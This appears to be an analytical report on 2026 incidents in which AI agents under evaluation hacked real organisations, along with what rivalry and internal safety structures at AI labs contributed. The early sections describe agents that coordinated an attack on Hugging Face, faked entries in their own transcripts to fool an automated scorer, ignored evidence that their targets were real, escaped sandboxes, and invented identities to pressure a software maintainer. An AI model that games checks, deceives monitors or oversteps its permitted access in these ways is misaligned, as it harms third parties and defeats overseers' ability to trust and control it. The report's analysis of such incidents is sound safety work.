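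METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

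Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags for full marks.

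Agents also practised faking the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. But METR could not read everything, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the material. METR warns that this model often adopted the agents' view of events and made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

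### A testing firm that several labs shared

OpenAI ran ExploitGym itself, but in the other cases outside evaluators ran the tests and were part of the cause. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

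All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a firm that simulates networks where labs can test their models' hacking skills. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it.

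The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, nor had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic writes that the companies might have found the open connection sooner if they had tested it beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly. It doesn't blame Irregular, and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

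The other labs assigned Irregular a larger role in their incidents. OpenAI attributed a similar breach to a misconfigured testing environment at Irregular, which had found the case itself, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Irregular answered that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The Information first reported Meta's case, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta would not give further details of what its model had done (WUWM, 2026).

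The blogger Willison (2026) notes that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. This does not show whose mistake let the model reach real companies.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as "unintentionally made available". CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm attributed the incidents to a human oversight, but also argued that a full test of hacking skill needs internet access. An unnamed source told Axios that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

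These versions call for different repairs. If somebody left a connection open by accident, a check before each run would find it. But if Irregular's staff wanted the connection and the lab's staff believed there wasn't one, Irregular could have checked its own work and found nothing wrong. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" fits the second version better. Outsiders can't easily tell which version is right. The Record quotes a critic named Woodward, who complained that Irregular's explanation gave no dates and did not say who was responsible for the repairs, so an outside reader could not test any of it.

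The labs' disclosures also overlap. Irregular told CTech that different models had attacked the same poorly protected real domain, although in most runs the models kept to the simulated target. Several of the incidents may therefore be one fault counted more than once. Labs hire outside evaluators partly for a check independent of their own mistakes. But Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by early August models from three labs had hacked outsiders during Irregular's tests. This is a common-cause failure across companies, since the labs had separate staff and rules but relied on the same firm.

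### A public evaluator with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had an incident of its own in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do.

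In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but a human maintainer refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the agent's behaviour the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without instructions to deceive. Willison was more surprised by the open connection than by the attacks, which he found "entirely unsurprising" given that connection and with the filters off.

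AISI's explanation includes several organisational failings. Errors in some prompts led agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, and the unsanctioned activity went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is the kind of outdated belief that Turner described.

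The unsanctioned activity began four days after OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face. AISI sells no models and has no competitors, so commercial rivalry cannot directly explain why it left the connection open. Rivalry could still have contributed indirectly, for example if the labs' release schedules left evaluators too little time to prepare, but AISI doesn't list time pressure among the causes.

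### Who created, missed and caught each hazard

| Case | Who created the hazard | Who missed it | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, through its training and test set-up | OpenAI's staff, in May, June and early July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI a week later |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic and Irregular | Both companies and at least two victims | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
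| OpenAI's models in Irregular's test | Irregular, by OpenAI's account | Unclear | Irregular |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Irregular, by Meta's account | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's model at three companies, May | Unclear (Irregular ran the test) | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | AISI | AISI, for up to three days | A software maintainer and AISI's security staff |

The Hugging Face case most strongly supports the view that the lab itself is the main source of risk. OpenAI's staff had chances to change course in late May, on 27 June and before the restart on 7 July. Together, they had most of the information they needed, but it was spread among people who didn't share it. Normalisation of deviance may also have contributed, since the message board had been there for weeks without causing visible harm, but OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasoning.

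The cases at Irregular and AISI are a problem for the view that more outside evaluation will make labs safer. Evaluators are part of the outside layer, and here they helped to create the danger they had come to measure. Each new evaluator also adds a place where a powerful model runs with its safeguards off. The argument for public oversight depends more on investigators and regulators who can compel changes, and none of them had a chance to act before these attacks. Their absence is consistent with the claim that weak oversight lets accidents happen, but it doesn't show that a regulator would have noticed what OpenAI's own staff overlooked.

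People outside all three layers did much of the work of stopping the attacks. They included one of the victims, Hugging Face, and a bystander, the maintainer who refused the malicious code. Labs can't count on such help, since two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing.

In these disclosures, the only visible effect of one lab on a rival was helpful. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published its own failure, and within a day or so Anthropic found breaches that had gone unnoticed since April.

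### Whether the models themselves are the source

Someone could accept every entry in the table and still object that it leaves out the main source of the incidents, misalignment, meaning that the models' behaviour departed from what their developers wanted. On this view, a model that refused to attack strangers would have been harmless even on an open connection, and organisation would only affect whether anybody caught the models that didn't refuse.

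METR's findings support this objection. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly took part.

AISI's results also suggest that the models contributed to the incidents, because agents in similar conditions behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. The comparison is rough because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and the faulty prompts may not have affected all the models equally.

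Anthropic's three models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

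But models learn their behaviour in a lab's training runs. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded some of the conduct that later caused the incidents. One agent, given the task of recreating a hidden program, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over part of one training run, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. The research model that led the attack was also in training while the first message board was open, so OpenAI's failure to close the board in May may have helped teach the model to use one in July.

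The same model also behaves differently depending on how a lab sets up the test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise systems outside the test when given the instructions and tools used in its commercial products. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than misalignment, because it had told Claude that nothing it could reach was real. This judgement is fair for much of what Claude did, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a company was real. Anthropic also has an interest in this judgement, since a faulty connection is easier to fix than a model's character.

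The disagreement depends on whether a better-run lab could have trained an equally capable model that reliably stayed within its limits. If it could, misalignment is one more result of how a lab works. If nobody yet knows how to train such a model, even the best-run lab faces the same danger and can only contain the model or decide not to train it. The incidents don't settle this. OpenAI identified much of the rewarded cheating afterwards, when it had better search methods and knew from the attack what to look for, so a more careful lab might not have spotted it in May either. But OpenAI could have avoided this particular accident without a perfectly aligned model. It already knew in early July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it could have kept the tests off until it understood why.

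### What a few disclosed near misses cannot show

These cases came to light because people looked for them and published them. Suppose one lab has ten breaches in a year but keeps poor records, so it finds only two and discloses both. Another has four breaches, finds them all and discloses them. The second lab is safer, but its public record shows twice as many breaches. Ranking labs by the number of disclosed incidents would therefore penalise the labs that search hardest.

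Anthropic found a breach in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. These rates are hard to compare too, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts and its agents had open internet access by design.

All the cases also come from tests of hacking skill, in which evaluators asked models to attack something and usually switched off the filters. They are weak evidence of how accidents would begin in ordinary use, or with a model that damages research or helps to design a pathogen. They do not show which layer would matter most in a catastrophe either. Hugging Face had time to notice the intrusion and stop it, but the victim of a catastrophic accident might not have time to do so.

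The companies involved wrote most of the record. OpenAI had outside lawyers working on its response, and California's attorney general is investigating it. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR saw more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the reasoning of its staff.

That gap makes it especially hard to judge the effect of rivalry. All the labs in the table were competing throughout, so there is no calmer period for comparison. Evidence of competitive pressure would more likely be in a manager's messages about a release date than in a technical timeline. OpenAI gives no reason for resuming its tests on 7 July, two days after it had found the takeover. Staff may have restarted them because they feared falling behind a competitor or because they believed the repairs had worked.

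## Whether rivalry makes organisations less safe

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who each played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. Players often gave up safety for speed, as the race models predict, but they didn't respond to danger in the way the researchers had expected.

### Strangers in a race

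In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a safe opponent it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

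Only a player who won or tied could lose all their points from the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those points.

These rules make a little recklessness very attractive. The table applies them to a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses safe development.

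| Maximum risk | Expected points, always safe | Expected points, unsafe once | Expected points, always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player does far better with one unsafe round than with none, because the half-step lead it gives is enough to win the whole prize. An opponent who sees that lead can play an unsafe round too, and the first player then needs another.

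Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a separate gambling task would identify the players who took more risks. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference: one caption describes the 10% group as playing more safely than the others, while the regressions imply that it played less safely, as one would expect when danger is low.

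The main findings come from analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. In the analysis planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, a difference that just misses statistical significance.

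The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis ignores how the player began the race. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Players' choices did vary more with the state of the race than with whether the risk was 60% or 90%, but mostly because players copied each other.

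Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much rivalry adds to unsafe behaviour. That would take a comparison group of people who developed the same technology alone. Reckless players could also harm only themselves, and they kept all their points if they lost, whereas a lab that comes second can still cause a disaster that harms other people. Players saw each of their opponent's moves as it happened, while a lab sees its rivals' products but seldom their test schedules.

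Firms also differ from individuals in ways that could make them more or less cautious. A player had two minutes to decide and nobody to consult, whereas a lab has weeks and employs some people specifically to resist hasty decisions. Its investors and sales staff, however, may press for a quick decision. The game is reasonable evidence that people tend to take risks when a rival does, but it is weak evidence of how strong this tendency is in a company.

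### Airlines with thin profits

Real companies have decades of records, but no one assigns their rivals at random. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, with its accidents in the following year. Using the earlier margin matters because accidents also reduce profits. She allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

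An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. But the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so it is unlikely to exist just because some airlines had managers who were better at both profits and safety.

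The link between margins and accidents seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines in Rose's sample, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with roughly 2 to 3% fewer accidents. At the largest airlines, margins had no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may have watched them more closely. If the second explanation is right, outside oversight can weaken the effect of financial pressure on safety.

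However, a company can have thin margins without having rivals, or have fierce rivals and still be rich. Congress began to let American airlines choose their own fares and routes in 1978, which tested the effect of competition more directly. New airlines entered the market and others disappeared, but Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards.

A later study suggests that the relationship isn't linear either. The management scholar Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. He found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and became about 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below it. Managers who can just reach a target may be tempted to save a little on safety, while those far above or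 below it have less to gain from doing so.

Frontier labs are unlike an airline that can't afford maintenance. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so it can pay for as many safety tests as it can find people to run. If competition makes such a company less safe, it is probably by making time scarce. Madsen's finding may therefore be more relevant than Rose's, if a release date affects a lab in the way a profit target affects an airline. When a lab can only just meet its release date, it is most tempted to skip a test that would delay the launch by a week.

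### Reactors that had to compete

American nuclear power allows a clearer comparison, because only some plants faced competition. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity on competitive wholesale markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold plants with the change at the others over the same years. If unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight elsewhere, Hausman would attribute a fall of two a year to the sales. In the actual data, safety improved at the sold plants, which had fewer fires, fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Their workers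 also received less radiation, and the plants produced considerably more electricity.

Hausman thinks reactor owners who sell at market prices have more reason to prevent safety problems, because these can shut a reactor down. Running an existing plant is cheap, so these owners lose a great deal of profit each day of an outage. A regulated utility could pass many of its costs on to customers and had less to lose.

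The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared, or absent. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods, and found a much weaker effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that competition had made the reactors more dangerous, as opponents of deregulation had feared it would.

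Hausman attaches two conditions to her result that matter for AI. The result depends on a regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant, which makes carelessness expensive. It also concerns common, minor events, because nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. An owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, so the wish to avoid outages may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

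The nuclear plants weren't racing to be first, either. If a reactor returns from maintenance a month late, its owner loses a month's sales, but no competitor permanently captures the electricity market. A lab that believes the first company to reach some level of capability will get most of the rewards has a stronger incentive to avoid delay. The nuclear evidence is good reason to doubt that competition in general makes firms careless, but it doesn't show whether a race to be first does.

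### Boeing's answer to Airbus

The development of the Boeing 737 MAX was closer to a race. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing could design a new aircraft or put new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. Barkett and colleagues explain that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and that regulators could certify the result as a variant of the old aircraft, which would spare airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. In July 2011 American Airlines agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets, and Boeing committed to the modified 737 within weeks.

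The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations, but during development engineers gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data set it off repeatedly. The pilots couldn't overcome it, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

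Rivalry explains much of this. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have had time for a new design that didn't need MCAS. Boeing also competed for customers by promising that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. Congressional investigators found that it had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines $1 million less per aircraft if the regulator required such training. An engineer who wanted to tell pilots more about MCAS was therefore proposing something that could trigger the discount.

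But the rivalry didn't force Boeing to make MCAS depend on one sensor. The 737 MAX had two such sensors, and after the crashes Boeing changed the software to compare them. Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster. Competition put Boeing under pressure to hurry, but the particular mistakes came from its own engineering and from a regulator that let Boeing's employees do much of the checking.

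The Chernobyl nuclear plant had no commercial rival, because the Soviet state owned the reactor, the company that ran it and every possible competitor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes the accident of April 1986 to events inside the plant that human error made worse. Staff were about to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. An electricity grid controller in Kyiv asked them to keep supplying power for several more hours, so the test fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. Operators had switched off some safety systems and let the reactor fall into an unstable state. Because of a design flaw, inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Officials had known of this flaw for years but hadn't properly warned the operators.

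Production pressure caused the delay at Chernobyl, but it came from a grid that needed electricity, not from a competitor. Cold War rivalry between states may still have contributed to Soviet secrecy. The case suggests that a single, publicly owned AI project would not be safe merely because it had no competitors. It would still have deadlines and superiors who want results, and it might be able to keep its faults secret more easily.

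### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a safety rule and gave competition as a reason. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, had committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

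Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also gave two reasons that had less to do with rivals: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to put in place without industry cooperation.

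This is strong evidence that rivalry affects what a lab is willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what a lab does, since a company can break a strict promise or behave better than a loose one requires. A lab that wanted to keep training for revenue would also have good reason to blame its competitors, and an outsider could distinguish the two motives only by seeing the lab's private discussions.

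### The pauses since July

Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each unilaterally slowed some of their work. In the simplest race models this is unlikely, because a lab that slows down by itself loses its lead.

| Lab | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A late stage of training for its newest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products |
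| OpenAI, September | The same stage of training, and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Attempts by its own agents to break out, as a security test |
| OpenAI, autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned date | Work on GPT-6.2, released on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects |

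The training OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In August OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing and that its safeguards had to stay ahead of them. It has also committed to slowing or stopping whenever it can't sufficiently protect a system. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though the company did not announce this until 23 October.

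OpenAI used the pause to repair security flaws it hadn't known about. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that agents in its security tests had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through these flaws. A lab that thought only about its competitors would have preferred to keep training and hope that no agent found them.

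It is harder to establish how much OpenAI lost by pausing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant expense and delays to frontier research. In mid-August many projects were still waiting to move to safer computers. The new monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and this expense continues long after a pause ends. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for a separate expense, the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July hack. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. None of these figures includes the customers or the technical lead that OpenAI lost, which would matter most in a race.

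Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after a model had escaped. After an escape, a company has selfish reasons to stop, because another could bring lawsuits and stricter laws. Anthropic's delay is therefore a better test of whether a lab will slow down while its rivals continue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to UA.News, he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were following.

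OpenAI went on releasing products during Anthropic's delay. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame about reporting by Axios, notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November and began to add a conversational version to ChatGPT six days later. These releases are not evidence that OpenAI was responding to the delay, because it must have done most of the work on the models earlier. A decision to exploit the delay would appear first in OpenAI's training schedule, which is private.

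By early December OpenAI's two training pauses were over, neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and Anthropic expected to start pretraining in January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safety work had not progressed far enough by then. Whether he does will be more informative than the first six weeks of delay, because a leading lab might be able to wait that long without losing its position. If a competitor releases a clearly better model in January, Anthropic's February policy would not require it to keep waiting, since the policy said a lab without a lead need not do so.

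### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also make carelessness expensive. According to Rose, passengers, employees and insurers all have good reason to watch an airline's safety and to punish one that neglects it. If they can tell which airline is safer, that airline can charge higher fares, attract staff for less pay and get cheaper insurance. A monopoly would face less of this pressure, because its customers and staff could not switch to a rival.

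An AI lab's business customers have similar power. A bank that uses agents to handle its records will leave a supplier whose agents delete them or break into another company's systems. Like the outages that reactor owners fear, these failures are frequent enough to notice and hurt the company that causes them. The incentive is much weaker for a model that customers never use, because the bank can't see how well a lab isolates a research prototype and may not care as long as its own service works. Competition for customers should therefore make products safer before internal research, which was the source of the July intrusion.

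Skilled staff know more than customers do about how careful a lab is. Few people can train or test a frontier model, so rival labs want to hire them, and those who think their employer is careless can leave. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after he resigned from OpenAI. A manager who expects such departures has a reason to keep safety researchers satisfied.

But the freedom to change labs can also concentrate careful people in careful labs. Suppose two labs each have ten safety researchers, and four move from the worse lab to the better one. The industry still has 20, but the worse lab now has only six to watch models that are just as dangerous as before. When an accident at one lab could harm everyone, the weakest lab can matter more than the average one, so the move might raise the total risk even if each researcher chose sensibly.

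### How to find out

Accidents are too rare to show whether labs take more risks when a rival gets ahead. Testing happens before every release, so it would provide more data. A researcher could record how much testing each lab had planned for its next model, wait for a competitor to release a better one, and then compare the plan with the testing the lab actually did.

Hausman's method for studying reactors would suit this question. Suppose a lab with a directly competing model cuts its planned testing from 30 days to 20 after a rival's release, while a lab that sells something different goes from 30 to 27 over the same period. Better testing software might have saved both labs three days, and the competing lab's other seven would be the estimated effect of the rival. The number of planned tests that managers cancelled would be a better measure than days, because a shorter test can be just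 as good if its slow part has been automated.

Safety staffing changes more slowly, but it could be measured every quarter, along with safety teams' share of computing power. If managers moved people from safety to product work each time a competitor pulled ahead and never moved them back, the effect of rivalry would build up even if no test became shorter.

Such records could also separate the influence of rivalry from that of a lab's own organisation. If all the labs cut their testing by similar amounts after the same release by a competitor, however they run themselves, that would favour the view that competition is the main source of risk. If labs whose safety staff can block a launch kept to their testing plans while the others cut theirs, that would suggest that internal organisation matters more.

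Labs often time their releases with one another in mind, which would make the comparison less reliable. It is therefore best to study sudden changes that no lab chose, such as the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, which removed a leading product from the market. If fear of competition from Fable 5 had been leading OpenAI and Google to shorten their tests, their staff should have had more time for testing in the weeks after the suspension. Researchers could check the two labs' calendars from that June to see whether staff used that time.

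## Whether people inside a lab can stop work and report danger

A lab under pressure from a rival will keep to its testing plans only if somebody inside it can refuse to cut them, and refusing can harm that person's career. Suppose one severe alert in 50 is the start of an accident that would cost the lab $500 million, and stopping a run costs $2 million. Stopping at all 50 alerts costs $100 million and saves $500 million, so the lab should always stop. But an engineer who stops every time delays her colleagues 49 times for nothing, and the one stop that prevents an accident may look like another false alarm because no accident happens.

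If a manager's bonus depends on a release date, stopping the work costs him money now, while a risk he ignores may do no harm until he has moved to another job.

A lab can change some of these incentives. It can judge a decision to stop by what the person knew at the time rather than by whether the danger proved real. It can also plan for, say, five lost days a quarter, so that an ordinary stop doesn't delay the release and nobody has to apologise for it.

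There is some evidence that OpenAI executives put a release schedule ahead of a safety warning from employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter to the company from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the representatives wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, and a release date can matter to a company for reasons other than its rivals. If the account is accurate, though, the warning reached people who could act on it, so better reporting channels would not have helped.

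### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

At US airlines, the captain and a dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, share legal responsibility for each flight, and both must agree that it can leave safely. Either can hold the aircraft, even if a manager wants it to leave on time. A lab could similarly require a safety engineer and the head of a project to agree before a risky run starts, and let either of them stop it alone.

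Engineers can usually resume training from the last saved copy of a model, so pausing a run for an hour often delays it by little more than an hour. Deciding when to restart is harder, because by then the team is behind schedule and believes it has fixed the problem. If the same team also decides whether the fix is good enough, the authority to stop may lead to only a short delay. It would be better to give that decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the schedule, and to set out in advance what the team has to show.

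Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. This also makes it easier for an individual to stop work, because the engineer on call is following a rule and no longer has to defend her own judgement that the danger was serious enough. But the rule's effect depends on which alerts count as severe. If a lab has 20 severe alerts a week and each one stops a large run for three hours, the run is idle for 60 of the week's 168 hours. Managers would then have a strong reason to reclassify the alerts as minor. Reducing false alarms therefore helps protect the authority to stop.

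Formal authority is also useless if nobody recognises the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop work they thought unsafe. In April 2010 the crew should have realised from a pressure test that the well wasn't sealed. They discussed the readings, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

### Three lines of defence

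Somebody also has to check whether such rules work in practice. Banks and many other large companies divide this work into "three lines of defence". Operating teams are responsible for the risks of their work. A separate risk function advises and challenges them. Internal audit, which takes no part in operations, checks whether the other two are doing what they claim.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett of GovAI (2023) argues for bringing this arrangement to AI. His argument starts with the board, whose outside directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Those executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. Internal auditors report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. If a chief risk officer told the directors that a model's risk was low, the head of audit would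 tell them whether the method behind that estimate was sound.

Auditors in a lab might trace 20 security alerts from the past quarter to see whether each one reached someone with the power to stop the work. If five of them ended in a chat channel that no manager read, the board would learn of the fault before an accident exposed it. OpenAI's leaders lacked roughly this kind of warning in early July. Schuett also wants auditors to check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks. When a framework requires a pause if safeguards are inadequate, the people who would have to pause have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. Auditors could sit in on the discussions where staff make that judgment, interview staff and read the documents.

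When he wrote, Schuett found no sign in public information that any frontier lab had an internal audit function. He acknowledges that such a function slows decisions, and he thinks it might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety work. He also notes that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, he adds, and there is no established method for auditing a lab's safety work.

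Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, mostly in companies' finances. Much of this evidence is correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security before the financial crisis, partly because risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Safety staff at a lab could easily lack that status too.

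### Directors and written answers

Auditors who report to a board depend on it to act on their findings. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the chief executive override the company's safety advisers and let the board overrule the chief executive. But in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI published the framework, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back within days, after more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave. Although the dispute was not about a particular dangerous model, it suggests that directors would find it hard to block a launch that staff and investors badly wanted, even with the formal power to do so.

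A more modest remedy is to make managers answer safety objections in writing. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, and a senior official may still reject it but has to give written reasons that others can read later. The employee can appeal. If OpenAI had had such a rule, the executives who reportedly wanted tests to move fast would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to run them without better monitoring, and a director or an auditor could have found that explanation before July.

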